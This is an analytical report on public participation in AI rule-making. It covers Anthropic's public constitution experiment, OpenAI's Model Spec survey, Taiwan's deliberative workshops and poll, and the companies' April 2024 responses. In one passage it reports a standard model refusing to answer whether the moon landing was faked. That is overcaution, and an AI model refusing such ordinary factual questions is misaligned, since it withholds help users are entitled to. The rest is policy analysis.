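Statement A wins an ordinary count by three votes. But most of the small group doesn't support it, so its GAC is less than half that of statement B. (Polis adjusts the percentages slightly to allow for small numbers of votes, which hardly changes the result here.)

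The formula ignores group size, so opposition from a group of 50 people can give a low score to a statement that a group of 100 strongly supports. This is deliberate, because the measure is meant to keep minorities from being outvoted every time. But it doesn't protect a minority that is too small or scattered to form its own group.

Scores also fall as the number of groups rises. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 if there are two groups and 0.59 if there are five. Any cut-off therefore makes sense only for a particular set of groups.

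### From votes to a constitution

The cut-off for public statements in Anthropic's experiment was 0.723. The researchers set it by counting 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, then working down the ranking of public statements until they had 95 ideas there as well. They wanted the two documents to be of similar length because they hadn't modified the training method and thought it was more likely to work on something familiar. This was a sensible engineering reason, but it was unrelated to what the public wanted.

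The threshold was also demanding. With two groups, a statement needed about 85% support in both, or at least 72% in one if the other was unanimous. Both statements in the example above would have fallen well short. Statements that meet such a threshold are mostly uncontroversial, like "Choose the response that is most friendly". Huang and colleagues found broad agreement among participants and hoped this meant that public input could transcend partisan divides. But they also acknowledged that people who agree on a broad principle may disagree about how to apply it. Almost everyone wants a chatbot to be unbiased, for example, but people disagree about how it should answer a question about abortion.

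The participants voted alone, so they could not have those arguments. In a deliberative poll, such as the one Taiwan held in 2024, people discuss the issue with each other first.

The researchers then edited the public's statements. Moderators had already removed those they considered irrelevant, including one saying that the AI should report illegal activity, because a constitution alone couldn't make the model do that. The researchers merged statements that overlapped, reducing ten about bias and objectivity to four, so that an idea wouldn't carry extra weight just because several people had submitted it. That is defensible, but Anthropic's own constitution repeats itself freely and uses the word "harmless" six times, so the public's list lost some emphasis that the company's list kept.

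Finally, the researchers reworded the statements because the training method requires instructions for choosing between two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This usually made little difference, but it sometimes turned a prohibition into a matter of degree. For example, one participant had written that the AI should never override the law. The researchers merged this with a similar statement, and the final instruction was to choose the response that is "as law abiding as possible".

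The public was also not asked what the model should do when principles conflict. Under the constitution, the model should give the most helpful answer and also the most law-abiding one. These principles conflict when a user wants help breaking a law, and the model was left to choose between them.

About half of the concepts in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and tended to describe good behaviour instead of listing things to avoid. The public also asked for the response with "the least jealousy towards humans".

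### How the model turned out

The training method, Constitutional AI, has two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using a principle from the constitution and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the model produces pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks whichever fits a principle better. The developer uses these choices to train a second model that scores answers, then trains the first model to produce answers that score highly.

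Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one. They kept everything else identical, including the random seeds, so any real difference between the models should come from the constitutions. This is much better evidence than most public consultations produce.

The public constitution didn't make the model less capable. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and language understanding, the public model scored 72.3% and the standard model 72.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the public model scored 85.6% and the standard model 85.2%.

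The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a test that includes questions that can't be answered from the text provided, such as whether the old man or the young man had trouble with his phone. A biased model picks the answer that fits the stereotype. The public model was less biased than the standard one in all nine areas tested, including age, religion and race. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, and the researchers suggest that the public's principle about accessibility may be the reason. That's plausible, but they didn't check it by training a model without that principle.

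Human raters also compared the models in conversation and found them about equally helpful. On harm, the models differed by 22 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, a gap that was only just statistically significant. With that gap, one model wins about 53 comparisons out of 100. The paper calls the measure "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the table, so it isn't certain which model did better.

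Another test measured how closely the models' answers matched the political opinions of different groups of Americans. The model trained on the public's rules matched every group, from very liberal to very conservative, less well by two or three percentage points. The public had asked for an impartial model, and the researchers think the match was weaker because this model more often declined to give an opinion.

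The public model was more forthcoming about facts than the standard model. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. Two of the researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences between the models, so these examples don't show how common the differences were.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of the tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. The tests showed that changing the constitution changed the model, mostly for the better, but not that the thousand participants got the chatbot they had asked for. The participants were all American, and people in other countries might want something different. Taiwan has since gathered principles from its own public for TAIDE.

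### Where the public's principles went

The public model was an experiment, and Anthropic decided what to take from it. In the model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic said it had added a principle about respecting disability rights to Claude's constitution, based on the work with CIP.

One principle is a small result for 38,252 votes, but Anthropic itself credits public input for this change to a commercial product. OpenAI's 2023 survey led to nothing as clear. Anthropic's experiment had an advantage because its output was already in the form the company used for training, whereas a recommendation to "invest in literacy" needs somebody to work out what that means, find a budget and do it.

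In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the old constitution with a long document that mostly explains how Claude should behave and why. Anthropic said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but it did not describe a new public vote. There is no clear sign that the 2023 results shaped the text. The document includes some of the public's concerns, such as honesty, but Anthropic would have included honesty anyway.

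The new format may also make this kind of public input harder. A sentence that 85% of people agree with fits easily into a list of principles, but it's much less obvious how a thousand people could vote on several pages of reasoning.

### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a constitution is its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) reports that pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the revisions. The company published a fuller exercise in *Collective alignment* (August 2025).

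This time about 1,000 people from 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person looked at between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. They did not have to read the Model Spec, which is very long.

OpenAI then checked whether these preferences agreed with its rules. It gave the Model Spec to one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers according to those rules. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

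The 80% agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because some of it could come from the model and not from the Model Spec. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Where the Model Spec is vague, such a model may well default to answers people tend to like, and people will then agree with it.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed things the model missed, such as that people would want the AI to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read comments from a million people.

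OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, planned products and risks the survey couldn't capture. OpenAI had said it was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. It also sorted proposals into clarifications, where the public wanted what OpenAI already intended, and changes of principle, where the public wanted something different. It never asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

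One of the adopted changes was a fairly minor clarification about political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's announcement, gives the old and new wording. The old text allowed general persuasive political content as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new text allows political content for a broad audience on the same condition, and adds that this applies regardless of topic, politician or party.

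OpenAI turned down two more substantial requests, at least for the time being. Many participants wanted the models to write political content tailored to particular people, and OpenAI refused because of the risk of individual targeting on a huge scale. A large share also wanted erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but said it needed to do more research and product work first.

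The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) shows the results. The model may write a speech explaining why a candidate is the best choice, but it should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The document still prohibits erotica outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts, and notes that users had been asking for a "grown-up mode" since the first version came out in May 2024.

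The refusal on political targeting looks right. Participants judged one answer at a time, and a tailored letter to one neighbour is fairly harmless. The danger comes from sending ten million such letters, which the survey didn't require anyone to consider. But this also shows the limits of the method, since the company can design a survey that leaves out the wider consequences and then cite them as grounds for overruling the result.

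OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 12 September 2025, about two weeks after the announcement. In the notes for that update, OpenAI credited the survey with several improvements. It doesn't mention another round in its notes on later updates, up to August 2026.

Changing a written rule does not necessarily change what a model does. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' written rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed its rules 79% of the time on average, compared with 84% for Anthropic's best performer, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation, the part of the Model Spec that the survey helped to reword. OpenAI itself says that training has to catch up with the document. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) introduced a set of tests to measure how well models follow the Spec and reported broad improvement over successive models.

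According to the same post, anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text. People outside the company can send feedback, which OpenAI says has led to many changes, but they have no vote.

This was also true in 2023, but in 2025 neither CIP nor any other outside host acted as an intermediary. In 2025 OpenAI chose the prompts, supplied the model that interpreted the rules, drafted the proposals and decided which to adopt. Tang had warned Zaremba against this sort of arrangement. OpenAI did release the data, so outsiders can at least check its reading of the results. It also explained why it rejected proposals, which it hadn't done in 2023.

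### Anthropic's survey of 52,000 people

Anthropic has moved towards ordinary opinion research. In June 2026, it published the first results of a survey series called the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026). The polling company YouGov had surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025.

The survey had about 50 times as many participants as the 2023 experiment, so its figures are much more precise, with a national margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. The most common fear was job loss, at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency, meaning that people become unable to think for themselves, at 56%. Cognitive dependency is essentially the overreliance that ranked first in OpenAI's survey two and a half years earlier, so the 2023 result doesn't look like a fluke.

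Anthropic describes the fear of dependency on AI as mostly anticipatory. Only about a fifth of people worried about dependency said that losing access to AI tomorrow would disrupt them significantly, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. But the question doesn't quite measure what people fear, because someone can lose a skill without noticing, or miss a convenient tool without having lost any skill.

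In the survey, 71% of people wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 68% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats. When people chose the three measures that would do most to make AI benefit humanity, 47% included legal liability for AI companies, 44% included putting safety before growth, and only 27% included slowing AI development. Just 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, while 43% trusted independent experts.

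Participants chose from Anthropic's lists of hopes and harms and couldn't add their own statements, which Polis had allowed. The survey also didn't produce principles for Claude. It's much more useful for finding out what Americans think about AI companies than for deciding how a chatbot should answer a question.

Anthropic didn't promise to act on the answers or even respond to them, so it wasn't a committed audience in CIP's sense. It wrote that measuring the public's hopes and concerns more clearly would help it and other companies meet them. It also described its recent policy proposals as "relevant to these findings", but didn't say whether the findings had changed any of them. The proposals include mandatory independent testing of frontier models and a government power to block dangerous ones.

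## How Taiwan's ministry gathered public views

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs ran two public consultations on AI while Tang was minister. In 2023 it asked volunteers about generative AI in general. In March 2024 it invited a random sample of the public to discuss what large online platforms should do about false information. The second consultation was much better designed, and it produced the requests that Tang made to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI three and a half weeks later.

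### The 2023 vote and workshops

The first round opened in July 2023 with an online vote on Polis, the software that Anthropic's pilot also used. By 1 August, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes on 126 statements, according to *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Polis sorted 260 of the voters into three groups. One was optimistic about AI tools, one was fairly neutral, and one cared more about contact between people.

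The groups agreed on a lot. Of those who voted on each statement, 95% wanted AI output to be labelled with its sources, and 92% thought civil servants should be trained before using AI at work. Voters split almost evenly on whether they could trust the government to use AI in its own work, with 36% agreeing and 35% disagreeing. Only 48 people voted on that statement.

The English version of the results misprints the 35% as 5%. The correct figure is in the Chinese draft, *moda 官網 CIP 資訊*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. The translation also reverses another result. In the Chinese draft, 60% agreed that things people make themselves mean more than things AI makes, but the English version has them agreeing that things AI makes mean more. Anyone relying on the English page would think these voters' views were much more positive than they were.

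A team at National Chengchi University then chose six topics and ran day-long workshops in Taipei on 26 August and in Tainan on 2 September. Each workshop began with a short play. In one scene, an office worker with less than ten hours to enter a photo competition uses AI to help make the picture. A judge notices the use of AI and finds that part of the picture came from other people's work. After the play, participants sat at six tables, one for each topic. In the morning they discussed how AI would affect them, their industries and the country, and in the afternoon they turned their discussions into proposals for laws, programmes and competitions.

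The photo competition had a practical purpose because the ministry's Ideathon was itself a contest, and its organisers needed rules for entries made with AI. Participants at most tables in Taipei saw no need for a separate AI category as long as entrants recorded how much AI they had used. Participants in Tainan wanted categories based on the share of AI in the work, and they also recommended compulsory identification codes on AI-made works. Those in Taipei put more weight on official guidance and on companies reviewing themselves.

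Only 95 people attended the two workshops. Most had entered the Ideathon and volunteered, and the rest were invited experts. About 87% were under 50, and more than 60% came from digital technology or design. The organisers admitted that some participants didn't fully understand their table's topic, and suggested paying more attention to representativeness at future events. Yet the same report called the participants' views a sufficient "legitimate foundation" for national governance. The views of a self-selected group of 95 aren't enough for that, though they could reasonably inform the rules of a competition.

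### From the workshops to TAIDE

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs promised in *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues* (2023) to use the two discussions to adjust TAIDE, Taiwan's own language model. Tang had explained beforehand that the organisers would make a long transcript of the norms people agreed on, and developers would train a model on it until the model behaved "exactly the way the workshop's participants agreed that it should".

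That autumn, Tang told Deger Turan of the AI Objectives Institute, a research group that builds tools for analysing public input, that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs was using the transcripts "to constitutionally align TAIDE". Turan asked whether this meant Anthropic's method, and Tang said yes. The ministry's *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, which records the exchange, also shows that staff were still carefully reading and summarising the recordings by hand, and that Tang worried sarcasm would be lost in the process.

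Tang said the discussions had produced "some constitutional guidelines" for TAIDE, the science minister's model, and that "they're tuning it". By April 2024, Tang was telling the four companies that the workshops had "co-created" a constitutional document for training TAIDE, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*.

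That document does not appear to be public. Most of the workshop report's recommendations are addressed to officials or companies. A chatbot could follow the view of most Taipei tables that AI may coach people but humans must keep a share in decisions, but it couldn't act on a recommendation to hold regular public hearings. Somebody must therefore have selected and rewritten the material, and it's not clear who did or what they left out.

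It's also unclear where the workshop principles entered the training. A copy of the model card in Hugging Face's *TAIDE LX 7B GGUF* describes two steps. The developers first trained Meta's Llama 2 further on Traditional Chinese text. They then improved it at office tasks and conversation through instruction tuning, which means training on sample requests and good answers. The principles could have influenced those answers, but that's a guess.

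The available test results don't show what effect the workshops had on TAIDE. *Llama3 TAIDE LX 8B Chat Alpha1*, a hosting company's summary of a later version, gives an average score of 8.62 for translation, summaries, articles and letters, against 8.68 for GPT-3.5. A model can do these tasks well regardless of what people in Tainan think about AI. To measure the workshops' effect, the developers would have had to train TAIDE with and without the principles and compare the two, as Anthropic did with its public constitution. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for TAIDE.

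Tang nevertheless made a stronger claim in a later account, saying the 2023 assemblies "produced different constitutions (model specs) city by city". The report lists each city's recommendations separately, but they overlap a good deal, and it's hard to see how one model would follow two constitutions.

The text that went into TAIDE probably influenced it more than the workshops did. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, found in an investigation report (*調查報告*) that the team had collected its Traditional Chinese text without systematic planning and had only 58 datasets from the public sector.

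### How the 2024 poll worked

For the second round, the ministry commissioned a deliberative poll on information integrity, with surveys before and after the group discussions. Tang used this term for an information environment that gives people accurate, reliable information and exposes them to a variety of ideas. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University ran the poll with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The fullest account is Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*.

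The organisers first sent text messages to 200,000 randomly generated mobile numbers. The messages came from 111, a number reserved for the government so that people could tell official texts from scams. They invited people to register, through a link, for an online assembly on the afternoon of 23 March. The text did not ask the "one simple question" about what to do that Tang later described, though the linked form may have asked more. One suspicious recipient sent the message to Cofacts, a volunteer fact-checking service, where somebody replied that it was very probably genuine.

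The organisers received 1,760 valid responses and chose among them by stratified random selection. They grouped respondents by gender, age and place of residence, then drew at random from each group so that the final sample had the same proportions as the population. They also recruited digital practitioners (people who work in digital industries or news media) by sending the survey link to companies and through social networks.

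On the day, 447 people attended both sessions. The organisers put them into 44 online groups of about ten, 32 for the general public and 12 for practitioners. Tang rounded this to more than 450 participants, including 120 practitioners. The groups had no human moderator. Stanford's platform managed the queue of speakers, limited how long each could talk, encouraged quiet people to speak and transcribed the discussion in real time.

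Before the discussions, all participants watched videos of about four and a half minutes. The first session covered whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more, and how platforms should use AI to analyse new threats. The second covered how platforms should use AI to raise standards and to help users maintain information integrity. Each group chose two questions for a panel of experts (Liu, 2024, *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*). A total of 436 participants completed both surveys.

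### What people supported before and after

Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10, and the ministry counted a rating of 6 or higher as support. It published the final level of support for each proposal and, for most, how much support had changed, so readers can calculate the earlier level.

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
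| The government should bear primary responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should impose large fines on platforms whose misuse of AI harms it | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that violate standards until they pass a review | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should adopt new technology to detect AI-generated content | about 86% | about 89% |
| Platforms should require users to label or watermark AI content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
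| Platforms should detect and label AI content automatically | 92.8% | 88.4% |
| Platforms should notify users who have seen misinformation and correct it | 88.8% | 82.1% |
| Platforms should offer training to users who often see misinformation | not given | 75.0% |
| Taiwan's AI evaluation centre should test language models for information integrity | not given | 87.9% |
| Platforms' generative AI should draw on diverse sources | 92.8% | 90.1% |
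| It should rely mainly on internationally accredited sources | 86.6% | 83.7% |
| Platforms should suspend users who seriously violate standards until a review | 91.8% | 86.9% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% |
| Platforms should put educational messages in users' feeds | 92.0% | 82.7% |
| Platforms should make it easy to report content and to appeal | 90.3% | 81.9% |
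| An independent civic group should oversee fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% |

Support fell for 14 of the 15 proposals with a published change. Some of the falls were tiny, since one percentage point is about four people, but the overall direction is clear. The ministry thought people had become more cautious and found the subject more complex than they had expected. That seems right, and the ministry deserves credit for publishing figures that made its proposals look less popular.

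About 120 fewer participants supported disclosing algorithms after the discussion than before it, so they were not simply approving every proposal. The ministry didn't explain the drop. Participants may have heard that disclosure would help scammers get round the filters, or that companies would object to giving away trade secrets.

The poll didn't answer its first question, however. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, presents that question as a choice between self-regulation and government supervision. But the survey let people agree both that platforms should have primary responsibility and that the government should. The final figures imply that at least 71% agreed with both, so the poll shows that they wanted somebody to take responsibility, but not whom they would choose.

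Tang has since described a different result. In one account, Tang said that more than 85% of the assembly were happy with a "bundle" of three policies and that the other 15% could live with them. In another, Tang said that TAIDE had combined the proposals from all 44 rooms. The ministry's results include neither the bundle nor any role for TAIDE. Several individual proposals got about 85% support, but the figures don't show that 85% accepted a compromise or that everyone else could live with it. Tang also remembers the assembly as being about deepfake advertisements, but none of the 17 published proposals mentions them.

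### Who answers a text from the government

Fewer than 1% of the text messages led to a valid response. This is unsurprising for an unsolicited request to give up a Saturday afternoon, but it made the random selection less important than it sounds. The organisers could pick the right number of women over 60 from southern Taiwan, for example, but only from those who trusted the link, cared about the subject and were comfortable talking to strangers online.

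The participants were not representative of Taiwan's population. The organisers had planned for about half the sample to need a computer or the internet at work, in line with 53.6% of Taiwan's workforce, but the actual share was 92.7%. Roughly 88% of participants had a degree and more than a third had a postgraduate one, higher proportions than in Taiwan as a whole. Nobody from the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu took part.

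The ministry tried to make up for people missing from the sample by weighting, which means counting some respondents' answers more heavily. It weighted by gender, age and region but not by education, so the weighting couldn't correct the largest bias. Yet Tang later said the sample had the same breakdown as the population by "gender, education, place of residence, occupation".

The sample was more representative by age, with 29.4% of participants aged 60 or over. It also wasn't limited to the ministry's supporters, since only 59% of participants trusted the ministry before the event, compared with 68% afterwards. The 2024 sample was far closer to a cross-section of Taiwan than the 95 people at the workshops. It can fairly be described as a sample of educated internet users in Taiwan, who are still a useful group to ask about online platforms. However, the people it missed may be the most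 easily deceived by fake videos, and they might have wanted something different.

Another complication is that the assembly included practitioners. The plan was for about 50 of them in five groups, but there were 12 groups on the day, and 104 of the 436 people in the survey did digital work. The ministry argued that including them let the assembly reflect professional opinion as well as the public's. There is a good case for this, because someone who runs a news site knows whether a labelling rule would work. Putting practitioners in separate groups also stopped them from dominating the other participants.

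The published percentages combine practitioners with the other participants, so they don't show what either group thought. This makes little difference for most proposals. If a proposal got 85% support, about 80% of the other participants must have backed it even if all 104 practitioners did (ignoring the weighting). But for disclosure of algorithms, support among the other participants could have been anywhere from 42% to 73%, depending on what the practitioners thought. The ministry could have resolved this by publishing separate figures.

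### Who wrote the options

The university team that the ministry commissioned wrote the briefing handbook, which included arguments for and against each proposal. Seven outside experts advised on the contents, and participants rated the handbook 8 out of 10.

The list of proposals is a bigger problem than the arguments about them. All 17 call for somebody to take on responsibility or do more. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, especially when they give up nothing by agreeing, and the survey didn't make them choose between proposals or pay for any. The ministry also asked whether its own AI evaluation centre, which had opened less than four months earlier, should test for more things. One of the organisers, the Industrial Technology Research Institute, had helped set up the centre, and a negative answer would have been awkward.

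The questions participants raised themselves were often sharper. Participants asked how Taiwan could enforce a penalty against a foreign company, and what would happen if the fine was smaller than the profit from breaking the rule. They also asked how the government would judge whether AI-generated content was true, and how it could evaluate AI neutrally without suppressing free speech. The ministry listed these among the ten main concerns, but the survey has no figures on them.

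### What one afternoon can show

According to Tang, the deliberation lasted five hours. Even all of that time would have allowed less than 18 minutes per proposal, or under two minutes per person, and the experts' session took up some of it. Participants rated the platform 8.47 out of 10 for letting everyone take part, but only 7.04 for covering the important aspects of the subject. An automated facilitator can divide speaking time fairly, but it's probably less good at noticing when a group has overlooked something important.

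People learned a little, with the average score on the knowledge questions rising from about 3.5 correct answers to 4. The share who thought AI had positive effects on their daily lives rose by 9 points, and the share who thought it had negative effects rose by 19. One would expect both increases if people were thinking harder about AI.

The ministry reported no comparison group that answered the survey twice without attending, so it's difficult to say what caused the changes in opinion. The videos, the experts, the other participants or simply being asked again could all have played a part. The ministry also reported no later survey to check whether the new opinions lasted. The poll is good evidence of what these people thought on a Saturday evening after hearing some arguments, but weaker evidence of what Taiwan would think after a proper national debate.

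The organisers of the 2023 workshops acknowledged such limits. They wrote that addressing AI's problems requires people with real experience of using it, and that a discussion can't guarantee any effect on policy because that depends on the officials responsible. The 2024 organisers were more upbeat, calling their event a success and promising to hold more.

### What the ministry took forward

Shortly after the poll, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs announced three outcomes. The public should help make AI policy, including standards and penalties. Large platforms should identify doubtful content and either select reliable information or offer a way to verify it. They should also manage information and keep it secure, so that people can more easily choose a platform they trust.

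By 17 April Tang had made these outcomes more specific. Public involvement became an aim to hold at least two assemblies a year, and verification now included digital signatures. The last outcome changed most. Tang said large platforms should be evaluated on how well they identify deception and follow good cybersecurity practice. The March announcement hadn't mentioned evaluating platforms, but the discussion groups had asked for it, with published criteria and a role for ordinary users as well as experts.

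Tang then picked three proposals to discuss with the companies. The first was that they should clearly mark interactions with generative AI and cite its sources. The second was that they should suspend accounts that repeatedly post deceptive content until someone reviews them. The third was that makers of AI tools should add watermarks or provenance signatures, which are data attached to or hidden in a file that show where it came from.

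Fines and the suspension of AI systems had nearly as much support, but Tang left them off the list, which was reasonable for a meeting about what companies would do voluntarily. The request about watermarks went beyond what survey participants had supported, which was making users label their AI content. Tang wanted the companies that build the tools to do it, which is more practical because there are far fewer companies than users.

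## What the companies accepted and refused in April 2024

Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI met Tang on 17 April 2024 to respond to the three proposals from the poll. They also answered a fourth request, from the ministry itself, to let its testing centre, AIEC, try out their language models before public release. Anthropic was not among the companies, although it was a CIP partner like OpenAI. None of the four flatly refused anything, but nearly everything they agreed to was something they already did or had announced. The only substantial new offer came from OpenAI, which still had to discuss it internally.

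Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published a transcript, which the participants could edit for 14 days. Tang urged them to use the time to add links, dates and firmer answers, and Microsoft added a written reply. The companies therefore had two weeks to supply any date or promise that is missing from the transcript.

The people at the meeting probably couldn't have promised much on the spot. OpenAI sent Teddy Lee, whom it describes as a product manager on its Collective Alignment team, which works on public input. Microsoft's chief technology officer was on a high-speed train and couldn't talk. Anita Chen of Google and Max Chen of Meta both offered to consult colleagues or send details later. But Google, at least, had seen the question about testing some days earlier.

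| | Mark AI output and cite sources | Suspend accounts that keep posting deceptive content | Attach provenance signatures | Let AIEC test models before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Existing practice and announced plans; no promise to cite sources | Existing practice, with removal as the last step | Existing practice and work in progress | Open models: no permission needed. Chatbot: deferred |
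| Google | Existing practice | Announced plan; deferred on the date | Existing practice | Preferred to supply documents, then deferred |
| Microsoft | Earlier promise restated; nothing on sources | Existing terms of use restated | Earlier promise restated | Declined to comment |
| OpenAI | Existing practice | Existing practice; nothing specific on suspension | Existing practice and research | New offer, subject to internal talks |

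### Labels and sources

People wanted labels to tell them when they were talking to a machine, when AI had made a picture or video, and where a chatbot got its information. Because Tang put all three requests into one item, each company could answer the part that suited it.

Google gave the fullest answer. In March, YouTube had started requiring creators to disclose AI-made or altered content that viewers could mistake for a real person, place or event. The label appeared in the video's description, and also on the video itself for sensitive subjects such as health, news, elections or finance. YouTube could add a label when the creator hadn't. On sources, Google pointed to a feature of its Gemini chatbot that checks whether anything on the web supports an answer.

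Lee said that ChatGPT gave links when it drew on current news. Tang replied that linking to a source isn't the same as checking an answer against sources, which Gemini did, and asked what OpenAI offered. Lee described a list of official resources that OpenAI had built in by hand. For example, ChatGPT sends Americans who ask about local elections to canIvote.org and may send someone who asks about self-harm to a suicide hotline.

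That didn't answer the question, but it led to a small, useful exchange that wasn't on the agenda. Tang asked whether Taiwanese groups could give OpenAI a list of local resources, and Lee said his team would be the one to contact.

Meta's answer on chatbots was mostly about its assistant, which was available only in the United States and a few other markets. Max Chen said the assistant marked the images it made, and that its interface showed users they were talking to an AI even if the character had a name like John Doe. Chen didn't expect the assistant to be available in Taiwan any time soon.

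Meta already had a way for advertisers on Facebook and Instagram to disclose AI content, but as far as Max Chen knew, it had no equivalent for ordinary users. Timmy Lin, an official from the ministry's digital industries agency, had heard that Meta would start labelling AI content in May and asked whether detection would be automatic. Chen promised to send a link.

Max Chen also mentioned a public consultation that Meta had run with Stanford in the United States, Brazil, Germany and Spain. Participants had similar worries and also liked the idea of labels and citations. That makes the Taiwanese result more credible, but Chen did not promise that Meta's assistant would cite its sources.

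In its written answer, Microsoft restated a voluntary commitment it had made to the White House to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Microsoft also saw "benefit in requiring" labels on AI content "in important scenarios". This sounds like support for a rule, which is more than the other companies offered, but Microsoft didn't say which scenarios were important or who should decide.

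### When AI content is harmless

Max Chen's main objection was that a lot of AI content does no harm. Meta was willing to label AI content but wanted to remove it only if it broke the standards that apply to all other content. Tang accepted the distinction and suggested that a deepfake of Audrey Tang, made and signed by Audrey Tang, might not be harmful. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Global Taiwan Institute*, Tang had filmed one to prepare the public for fake videos.

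Meta was right about this. A rule that treated all AI content as suspect would catch jokes, art and much ordinary advertising, but it would miss a scammer who used a real photograph misleadingly.

Defining deception was harder. Max Chen wanted the definition to require bad or malicious intent, which clearly covers someone who fakes a video of a celebrity to sell worthless shares, but not a retired teacher who believes the video and forwards it to 200 people. Meta would have trouble telling the two apart from the posts alone.

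Meta's existing penalties also differed from what the public had asked for. Outside fact-checkers rate posts, and Meta reduces the reach of accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation before eventually removing them. Tang had asked for temporary suspension followed by a review. Removal is harsher than that, but an account could keep posting for some time before Meta removed it.

Google's penalties had a different target. Creators who consistently failed to disclose AI content might lose the content or their place in YouTube's Partner Program, which lets them earn money from their videos. This punishes people for not labelling, whether or not they deceived anyone. It could also leave a scammer's account open, since scammers make their money elsewhere. (Google did have a separate policy against advertisements that use manipulated media to deceive or defraud.)

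Google planned to introduce the penalties later in 2024, once creators were used to the new labelling tool. Tang asked how long this grace period would last. Anita Chen asked for time to find out, and Tang pointed out that Google could add the date to the transcript within 14 days. The published transcript doesn't include that date.

OpenAI listed uses its policies prohibited, including chatbots that pose as real politicians and applications that discourage people from voting. It had teams to enforce these rules, and users could report custom versions of ChatGPT that broke them. Lee didn't say when OpenAI would suspend an account. He pointed out that a fake can be very rare among the things people create and still reach a huge audience, so companies that make AI tools have to work with the platforms where the results spread. He said OpenAI was already talking to Meta and Google about this.

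Microsoft wrote that its terms prohibit illegal use and that it would handle violations under them. This committed Microsoft to very little, because plenty of deceptive content is legal.

### Signatures that come off

The companies agreed most readily on provenance signatures, presumably because they were already building them. OpenAI attached data in the C2PA format to images from its image generator, DALL·E, to show which tool had made them. Google had recently joined the steering committee of the group behind C2PA. It also used SynthID, which changes an image's pixels in a way people can't see but software can detect. Google applied SynthID to images from its Imagen 2 model in consumer products and to images advertisers made with its AI tools.

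Meta said it was working with the industry on a watermarking standard and on detection. Microsoft promised to deploy "new state-of-the-art provenance tools", again in line with what it had told the White House.

Lee acknowledged that the attached data can be lost. Anyone can take a screenshot of a picture, which leaves the data behind, and some platforms strip it when they shrink a file. OpenAI was therefore working on software to recognise DALL·E images without the data. Max Chen added that some open models would not follow the standard, so platforms would need to detect their output in other ways.

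Tang also had doubts about watermarking and detection. SayIt's *2024-03-19 Conversation with OpenAI* (2024) records that on 19 March Tang called them "fragile" and said that open-weight models regularly defeated watermarks. The same week, Tang told visitors from the Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, that watermarking could not work unless platforms were liable for the harm they caused.

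For advertising, Tang preferred the signature requirement that OpenAI had heard about in that March call. Scammers can get around watermarks, which identify the tool, by using a tool that doesn't add them. A signature identifies the advertiser, so the platform can reject unsigned advertisements and see when one person is behind advertisements that impersonate a thousand celebrities.

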